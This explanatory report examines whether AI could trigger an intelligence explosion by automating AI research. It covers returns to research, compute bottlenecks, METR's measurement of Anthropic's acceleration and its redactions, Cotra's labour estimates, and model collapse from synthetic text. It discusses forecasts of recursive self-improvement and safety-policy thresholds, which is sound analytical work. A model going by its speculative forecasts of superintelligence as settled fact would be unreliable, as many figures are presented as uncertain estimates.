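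The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers record how much each change improves its play, and Epoch AI converted those improvements into an equivalent amount of extra computing time. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting r is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 1.12. Each doubling would take 1.8 times as long as the last at the bottom of that range and 0.93 times as long at the top.

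Epoch AI's median estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, but none was statistically significant. Each estimate relies on a single average growth rate and uses the number of published authors as a proxy for research effort. The feedback loop depends on how much research AI can do per chip, but two of the estimates measure other kinds of efficiency. The computer vision estimate is based on how much computing it takes to train a model, and the reinforcement learning estimate is based on how much experience a system needs.

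These values are far above those for the whole economy. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.32 for the United States and got 0.25 when it repeated the calculation. At 0.25, each doubling would take eight times as long as the one before, even if AI did all the research.

For language models, Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. This is at the threshold, and the inputs are too uncertain to show whether r is above or below it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest, which would make r 0.37 or 0.83 with the same growth in effort. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold would make it 2.1. The forum post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the data are weak and the models misspecified, and that targeted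 experiments would help more than further fits to historical data.

Ideas getting harder to find does not by itself rule out an explosion, because r already accounts for it. Better software may make AI researchers more intelligent as well as more numerous. If each doubling of efficiency doubles research effort m times, each one takes 2^(1/r − m) times as long as the last, and growth accelerates when rm is greater than 1. With the central Stockfish estimate of r, m would have to exceed 1.2 for growth to accelerate.

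### Work that AI cannot do

People still do part of the research, and that part can limit how much AI speeds up a project. Suppose AI can do tasks that used to take up 90% of a project's time, and people have to do the remaining 10%. Even infinitely fast AI would make the project only ten times faster. To raise that limit, AI has to take over some of the remaining tasks.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this distinction. In the model, a 1% improvement in AI technology raises the research input from each unit of compute by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. If research tasks are done one after another, as in the example, research effort eventually grows at the slower of the two rates. Cheaper AI workers then add little unless they can also do more kinds of work. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments,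 so its conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

The same problem arises inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes, where AI helps improve only one of them. If each process uses half the compute, perfecting one can at most double overall efficiency. Low-level code that already gets half of a chip's possible performance can also improve only twofold. Progress would come in a growth spurt, accelerating and then stalling until AI can improve the other process.

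They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures. A loop confined to such work could make AI much better at optimising algorithms while helping the rest of the economy less. OpenAI's data on delegated tasks and METR's tests of research judgement both suggest that current AI is uneven in this way. The counterargument is that the human share of the work does not have to reach zero soon for progress to compound, because each time that share halves, the limit on speed doubles.

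### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and testing uses chips. Whether a growing number of AI researchers can get around a fixed supply of chips depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with a production function. The Cobb-Douglas function is

F = K^γ L^(1−γ)

where F is research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, L is the labour of people and AI, and γ is the weight on compute. If γ is one half, 100 times as much labour gives ten times as much research. More labour always helps, but by less and less.

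The more general function has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity measures how readily one input replaces the other. If it is above 1, labour can largely replace compute. If it is near zero, the two are needed in nearly fixed proportions, so more of one adds little without more of the other. At 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. The table holds compute at 1 and sets γ to one half.

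| Labour | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort, σ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| Research effort, σ = 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| Research effort, σ = 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how this affects the feedback loop when AI can fully replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still r > 1. If σ is 1, the condition becomes (1 − γ)r > 1, so r has to exceed 2 when γ is one half. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling and the loop dies out, unless each discovery makes later ones so much easier that even a constant human workforce would produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that exception fairly implausible.

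They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. If compute and labour are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. The companies did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, which would be easily high enough to allow an explosion.

But experiments have also grown. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers need some tests close to the size of the leading models. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced a company's total research compute with the number of such experiments it could run. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Elasticity cannot be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without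 extra experiments.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. They rest on 27 yearly observations, most of which have no figure for research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs 10%. A different constant ratio would leave σ unchanged, but a ratio that shifted over time could distort both results, especially the second, which in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed.

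Better AI researchers might also need less compute for each discovery. If they could reliably predict a large model's behaviour from tests on a model a thousandth of the size, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. This would change Whitfill and Wu's conditions if the ability to extrapolate kept improving along with AI, but not if the gain were fixed.

With an elasticity just below 1, the loop would eventually die out, but research could first become far faster than it is now. When γ is one half, the ceiling on research effort is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level, which is 2 when σ is 0.5, 16 when σ is 0.8 and 512 when σ is 0.9.

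Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring substitution between labour and compute directly, by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. A cheaper way would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Training time and scale

The formula for doubling times does not include the time it takes to train a new model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

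A fixed generation time still allows very fast growth. Suppose r is 2, efficiency improves only when a new model is ready, and the first generation of AI does as much research as everyone before it. Efficiency then rises from 1 to 4, 36, 1,764 and more than three million over four generations, or two years if each generation takes six months. This growth is faster than exponential, although it never becomes infinite. With r = 1, efficiency would double every generation, which is exponential growth. Companies could also shorten the generations, because more efficient algorithms train a model of a given ability in less time on the same chips.

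A more serious difficulty is that estimates of r come from years in which compute grew quickly. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, algorithms would improve more slowly once compute stopped growing, so these estimates might be too high for a loop that runs on software alone. Epoch AI gives a similar warning, since hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates and hardware progress may have made software progress possible.

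The reply is that compute is still growing, and AI may help pay for more of it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this economic loop to the technological one. In its simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. This answers the objection about scale, but anyone who relies on it has to give up the claim that software could explode by itself. Chips, power stations and factories take longer to build than software, so the economic loop should run more slowly than the technological one.

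All these models also need an upper limit. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe in *From AGI to ASI* that friction usually slows hyperbolic growth in natural systems long before the singularity and turns it into an S-curve. They consider it unknown at what point this would happen to automated AI research.

### How the AI Futures Model combines the parts

The AI Futures Model simulates most of these effects together, using effective compute as its main measure of AI's ability. Its first stage ends when AI can replace a company's entire coding staff. The AI Futures Project estimates when this will happen by extrapolating METR's time horizon, then adjusting for slower growth in compute and labour and for AI's help with research.

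Faster coding lets a company run more experiments, but coding labour and experiment compute are complements in the model, so each further gain in coding helps less. The second stage therefore depends on research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable without requiring more chips. The stage ends when AI matches the taste of the best human researcher and can do the whole job.

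In outline, the model multiplies taste by the rate of experiments to get research effort, which raises software efficiency with diminishing returns. Higher efficiency then improves taste. In the third stage, this loop can accelerate even without more compute or better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. It requires rm > 1, as in the simpler model, but m is now the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute.

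The simulations range from superintelligence within months of full automation to progress that speeds up and then slows unless compute is added. With forecaster Eli Lifland's settings, superintelligence follows full coding automation within a year in 26% of cases and within three years in 43%. Lifland's own probabilities are higher, at 30% and 60%, because the model omits automated chip design and production, and because companies with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs less compute.

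The percentages rest more on judgement than on measurement. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the settings have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The setting for taste is especially uncertain, because nobody has measured how quickly taste improves with effective compute, and the model extrapolates it far beyond the level of the best human researchers.

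METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out the most speculative assumptions, full coding automation and superhuman research taste. It still predicts that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032 in the median simulation. In most runs, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The forecast assumes that compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, so the slowdown in compute growth that some people expect around 2030 would push these dates back.

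### Naam's case against an explosion

In his September 2026 essay, Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, and he expects incredibly rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he doubts that even fully autonomous AI research would lead to runaway progress. He argues that real research is harder than the tests suggest, that impressive AI results bring sharply diminishing returns, and that ideas keep getting harder to find.

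Naam adds that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the current pace. The simple model supports this. With r = 1, research effort has to triple every year for efficiency to triple. If growth in staff and chips slowed to only double effort each year, AI would have to increase effort another 1.5-fold each year to prevent a slowdown. AI's contribution could therefore be large and growing without progress visibly accelerating.

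His estimate that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger uses the model from Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, the strength of the loop is the product of r, the gain in capability from more efficient software, and the gain in research effort from more capable AI. If it exceeds 1, progress accelerates even without any growth in people or chips. By their figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the ECI. If r = 1, the loop reaches a strength of 1 when those 4.5 points double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

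Naam's estimate implies a strength of only 0.1 to 0.2 today. Cunningham and colleagues use the same model but get about 0.6. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work that research productivity has risen about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At a strength of 0.6, with no growth in people or chips, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last.

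Both estimates are below 1, but they imply very different rates of software improvement. If the numbers of people and chips keep growing at a steady rate, feedback of strength s eventually makes software improve 1/(1 − s) times as fast as it would without feedback. That is 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast for Naam's range and 2.5 times as fast for a strength of 0.6.

Another method in the same paper helps explain the disagreement. Older studies imply that one more ECI point is worth as much as 15–30% more AI researchers. How much this adds to total research effort depends on AI's share of that effort. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, AI's share of research spending is a fair measure of it. Multiplying these figures, with r = 1, gives the strength of the loop.

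| Share of research spending that goes on running AI | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1–0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5–1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0–2.0 |

A share of 10% reproduces Naam's estimate. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on the real share, but think it is probably still low. On this evidence, Naam is more likely to be right about the present than the engineers' reports suggest, since people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

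The table also contains the best answer to Naam, which is that automation strengthens the loop. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have been below 1% at the start. If AI replaced all human researchers and experiments took little of the spending, the loop would be at or above the threshold. If experiments took half of all spending, it would be at or below it. Naam's claim about fully autonomous research therefore depends heavily on how much compute experiments need, which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates leave very uncertain.

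A higher r would also strengthen his critics' case, but by less than it seems. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and the productivity gain needed per point falls from 15% to 7%, below the 9% estimated from engineers' reports. But tenfold gains from algorithms and fivefold growth in compute should together have raised the ECI by about 25 points a year, and it has risen by 14 a year. Adjusting the model to match the actual rise raises the required gain to 13%, again above the 9%.

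Whitfill and Cunningham, in a note for METR (2026), list the ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, training compute and experiments. They do not find overwhelming evidence for any of these, and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Naam himself points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic about an explosion and doubts it matters much in practice. He expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all respects soon, whether or not an explosion happens.

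## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The strength of today's research feedback loop depends on how much AI helps the people who build AI systems. A randomised trial in early 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

### METR's trial and its sequel

METR ran the trial between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers overestimated how much AI sped them up, and METR (2025) thought this overestimation would probably occur in more settings than the 19% slowdown would.

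A second study began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

The true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer holds back the long task, the experiment will show no speed-up. Some developers also worked on other tasks while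 they waited for an agent, which made the time spent on each task hard to record.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off some participants. It concluded that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more.

### Surveys and lines of code

Surveys about how much AI helps people are easier to run than experiments, but less reliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said that AI had made them about three times as fast and had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2 (medians, which varied with the question). They estimated in retrospect that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when the developers in METR's trial were working more slowly with AI. The survey and the trial covered different people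 doing different work, so both results could be right, but the trial gives some reason to doubt the survey.

Anthropic has reported larger effects. Its *When AI builds itself* says the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

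METR researcher Kwa (2026) inferred from the same eightfold rise that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagreed. The inference assumes that each line of code is as good as it was before 2025. For example, if coding has a weight of one third in a Cobb-Douglas function, eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If each line is worth half as much, output rises only 1.6-fold.

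"Four times as productive" can also mean several things. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests a strict definition, fourfold serial labour acceleration. This means that AI is as useful to a company as having all its technical employees work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. In April, Redwood Research thought Anthropic was very unlikely to have reached this level.

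### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment of Anthropic avoids some of these problems by measuring how fast the company's models improve. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

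METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true speedup were close to 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, which also covers some unreleased models.

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
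|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. At the bottom of the wider range, acceleration would be almost zero.

METR suggests two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The best score on the public ECI also rose at about the same rate before and after GPT-5, so there is little sign that the industry as a whole has sped up.

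METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, progress would then be about 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI speeds it up by a factor of about 1.6. With the all-developer figure of 1.4 instead of 1.9, the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably influenced its start in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

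### How much weight the findings can bear

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

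The redactions make some findings harder to check than others. METR published the index scores, so others can fit their own trends to them, although they still have to trust Anthropic's benchmarks. The 80% estimate is expert testimony, because readers cannot see the reasons for it. So is METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Seeing the hidden evidence might not settle the matter, because METR describes much of it as open to several plausible interpretations.

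METR was free to publish its main conclusions, so the redactions are unlikely to hide an opposite verdict. But it depends on AI companies for access, and acknowledges that criticising redactions could reduce that access in future. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic's incentives are mixed. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it a reason to appear to be progressing quickly. But during the assessment, Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

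Anthropic's own estimates were similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

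The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

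### Was AI the cause?

The best alternative explanation is that Anthropic caught up with a change OpenAI had made earlier. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models were responsible when progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed that year, and Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up about twofold once, at different times. Nobody credits coding agents with the first speedup, because they were too weak then, so the second may simply reflect Anthropic's later adoption of large-scale reasoning training.

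METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can change how it trains its models without increasing compute any faster. The explanation also fits METR's view that something other than AI influenced the start of the acceleration. It would also account for the lower all-developer figure, because OpenAI's speed-up falls within METR's baseline period and raises the rate METR compares later progress with. METR disagrees about what keeps the pace high now, but most of its evidence for this is redacted. Anthropic's scores should follow one steeper straight line if reasoning training is the cause, but keep curving upwards if the cause is AI research labour and its importance keeps growing.

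Much of the rise may also be a single jump. Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its earlier Opus models, and a larger model can raise the scores all at once. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's chart with a jump at the first Mythos model and found that growth afterwards was 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier rate. dprkay still thinks the pace is now about double the old rate, but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. Hiring may also have contributed. Of the eleven researchers METR quotes, two mention it, and one of them considers it the largest factor.

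Together, these objections make a twofold speed-up caused mainly by AI less certain than METR's headline suggests, but they do not show that growth continued at its old rate. Even allowing for the jump, growth was clearly faster afterwards. Forecasters had also expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt predicted only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for 2026.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

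Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI is doubling the pace of progress, it must be speeding up human researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

The argument begins with effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration. Let w be the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms, and a the factor by which overall progress speeds up. Algorithmic progress then has to speed up by a factor of

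1 + (a − 1)/w

If a is 2, the result is 3 when w is one half and 2.5 when w is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

Cotra then assumes a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights on labour and experiment compute, so with compute fixed, research effort grows as the square root of labour. Speeding up algorithmic progress 2- to 3-fold therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

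Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute made up for ideas getting harder to find. A faster pace requires faster growth in labour, and since hiring continues at its old rate, AI's contribution has to keep rising. Cotra suggests that after several months of this, AI may be multiplying labour by about 10. This is serial acceleration in Redwood's sense, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate.

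The first step is sound, but its result is sensitive to the share of the acceleration that AI causes. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to the factors of 1.3 and 1.6 calculated from METR's figures, and to a full doubling. It assumes that compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve three- to tenfold, which puts w between 0.41 and 0.59.

| AI multiplies overall progress by | Algorithmic progress speeds up | Labour needed |
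|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5–1.7× | 2.3–3× |
| 1.6 | 2.0–2.5× | 4–6× |
| 2 | 2.7–3.5× | 7–12× |

The equal weights in the second step are a convenient guess. If compute had a weight of three quarters, doubling research effort would take 16 times the labour instead of 4. If it had a weight of one quarter, doubling would take 2.5 times the labour. With equal weights but an elasticity of only 0.5, extra labour can at most double research effort, so a 2.5-fold speed-up would also require more or better experiments. Cotra's estimate also assumes that experiment compute has grown no faster than before. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips, they needed less help from AI to achieve the same speed-up.

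The figures from the third step rise very quickly. Suppose algorithms used to improve threefold a year, research effort also tripled each year, and returns to research are 1. If algorithms now improve twice as fast, they improve ninefold a year, so research effort has to grow ninefold too. Staff and chips still supply only threefold growth, so AI has to supply another threefold each year, which takes nine times as much labour. The labour multiplier would start at 4, reach 12 after six months and 36 after a year. If algorithms improved three times as fast as before, it would rise from 9 to 81 in six months.

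Cotra's tenfold estimate therefore fits a speed-up that began a few months ago and is near the bottom of the range. A larger speed-up would have to be very recent, or returns to research would have to be well above 1. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain but says it matches informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their gain from internal models at about 12-fold. That agreement adds little support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic and judged that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the framing of the questions, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers from such surveys.

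### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra's most striking conclusion is that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The third step of the argument is a reason to doubt this extrapolation. If labour has to multiply ninefold in a year to keep algorithms improving twice as fast, AI's contribution could grow a lot without any further acceleration. Progress speeds up further only if better models add labour faster than ideas get harder to find. We can't tell whether they do from one year of scores with a single change of slope.

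Even continued acceleration might not produce superintelligence within the next year. If the pace doubled again smoothly over that year, Anthropic would make about 2.9 years' worth of progress at its old rate. That would produce superintelligence only if the best models are already less than three years away from it at that rate. METR's index can't show how far away they are, because it measures well-specified tasks and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum on many of its benchmarks. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, also rejects the inference that superintelligence in every domain would arrive soon after companies automate AI research.

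Mowshowitz takes the extrapolation more seriously, partly because METR found no clear bottleneck and other methods give similar dates. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, extrapolated from Anthropic's data on automation that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

### Delegating tasks and making progress

Todd extended data that sort work at Anthropic by level of automation. The share at Level 4 is heading towards 100%, while Level 5 remains at 0%. Narayanan, who replied to the chart in September, finds it unclear exactly what Level 5 would involve, but thinks it means full autonomy on a single task, which is still much less than an AI building its own successor.

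On this view, commentators who saw an approaching intelligence explosion in the chart had skipped several steps. Delegating a task to AI does not fully automate it, and automating every task would not automate the process that connects them. An automated process might not produce faster progress, and faster progress need not lead to further acceleration. Narayanan cites the moderate gains in software engineering, and also science, where individual researchers have become more productive but collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI could worsen that slowdown if everyone uses similar models and their ideas converge.

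Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. If they do, even fully automating the specified tasks would not cause a sudden change. Narayanan welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps people in control.

METR's assessment, published about six weeks later, weakens part of this argument because METR measured progress directly instead of inferring faster progress from how much work researchers delegate. But METR also found that AI cannot yet contribute autonomously to the most important parts of training, which supports Narayanan's claim that people remain essential.

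That human share is also a check on Cotra's estimate. A tenfold gain is possible only if work that AI cannot speed up takes at most 10% of a researcher's time. If AI multiplies overall progress by only 1.6, the gain in the table is four- to sixfold, which allows a share of up to 17–25%.

Speeding up one stage of research can also move the bottleneck to a later one. If AI helps researchers come up with ideas faster than they can test them, untested ideas pile up. AI researchers can run many of their tests on computers, so they may clear a backlog faster than laboratory scientists can, but if they had ten times as many ideas, they would still have to test them on the same chips.

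## Can models learn from text that models wrote?

Pretraining needs text, which faster research and more chips do not supply, and better results need exponentially more of it. In Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula, halving the part of the error that comes from limited text takes about 12 times as much text. Under their rule that parameters and text should grow equally, if compute grows fivefold each year, text must grow about 2.2-fold each year. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) puts the growth of web text at 3% a year.

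Language models can write as much text as anyone will pay for. If models learned as much from this text as from human writing, the shortage of human text would not matter. If each generation of models also wrote better training text for the next, progress could compound without new human writing.

### How much human text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues forecast in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) that AI developers would use up high-quality text by 2026. They have since predicted a later date, which Fortune (2024) attributes partly to new techniques, such as training several times on the same sources.

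The revised estimate, in the 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?*, starts with the web pages that search engines index, which hold about 510 trillion tokens (95% interval 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion). Villalobos and colleagues judged 10–40% of this text to be good enough for training and counted each usable token three to five times, because models keep learning when they see it again. This gave a stock of about 300 trillion tokens. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion and were growing 2.4-fold a year, so at that rate they would match the stock in about four years. The estimated date ranged from 2026 to 2032, with a median of 2028. Even if the stock were ten times as large, it would last only another 2.6 years.

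That range has now begun. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* cites Elon Musk's claim that AI has exhausted all human data and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's phrase "peak data", but rejects this way of describing the problem. AI companies are still paying for more human writing. In July 2026, the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported in *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* that the companies were buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million, and that booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months.

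Some sources of new text are shrinking. Programmers now ask AI instead of posting on Stack Overflow, a site where they answer each other's questions. The number of new questions there fell from more than 200,000 a month to fewer than 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT came out, according to 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026).

New web pages also contain more machine-made text. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Pew Research Center (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran an AI detector on 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of them. The detector had flagged only about 1% of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so false positives account for little of the 10%. The share was over a third among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but Pew cautions that only 10–15% of pages carry a date and that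 these are not a random sample.

### What machine-made text can add

A stronger model can write training text for a weaker one, which then learns things that its original training text never contained. The strongest model cannot benefit in the same way because no stronger model exists to write text for it, so the method does more to help weaker models catch up than to improve the best ones.

In rewriting, a model turns a human document into an encyclopedia-style article, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. The facts come from the original, but the model makes the wording clearer and may add its own knowledge or errors about the subject. Rewriting can help even when it adds no facts, because a model does not learn everything in a document the first time it trains on it. Repeating the same text also helps, but only for a few passes. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites experiments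 in which up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text, after which the gains fell quickly.

A model can also write new text from a short prompt, such as a topic for a textbook chapter. Nearly everything in the chapter comes from the model's memory, including its gaps and errors. Such text can contain new conclusions, but no new observations of the world. For example, a model that works through a mathematical problem may write down a result that no document states. Training on such results helps only if most of them are right.

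### How repeated copying destroys variety

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy when successive generations of models train on model output. The simplest example uses a normal distribution, or bell curve, which is defined by its mean and variance (a measure of spread). A researcher fits a curve to n measurements of people's heights, draws n artificial heights from it, fits a new curve to those, and repeats the process.

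The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the mean of the curve they came from, so the new curve is, on average, slightly too narrow:

expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With 100 samples, 90% of the variance remains on average after ten rounds and 37% after a hundred. With 10,000 samples, 99% remains after a hundred rounds.

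Statisticians can remove this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n when they calculate the variance. The average variance over many repetitions then stays constant, but the variance still collapses in almost every repetition. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves only 96% of the original variance. The average stays constant because the variance becomes enormous in a few very rare repetitions. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance tends to zero with probability 1 even with this correction.

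Rare things disappear first. If something makes up one in n of the original examples, there is about a 37% chance that n samples will not include it. No later model in the chain can then recover it.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model with 125 million parameters, further trained on Wikipedia text. For each block of 64 tokens, the model generated the next 64, and these outputs formed a dataset of the same size for training the next model. When they kept none of the original text, performance worsened "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When they mixed in a random 10% of the original text in every generation, the losses were minor. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced.

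### Why keeping the original data limits the damage

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that most such experiments throw away the old data in each round, whereas text on the internet accumulates. They trained series of small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on simple children's stories. The error rose from round to round when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data.

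They explained the difference with linear regression. Each model fits a linear relationship to noisy data, then generates noisy data for the next model. The table gives the error relative to the first round.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data replaces old | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| New data replaces old, in growing amounts | 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
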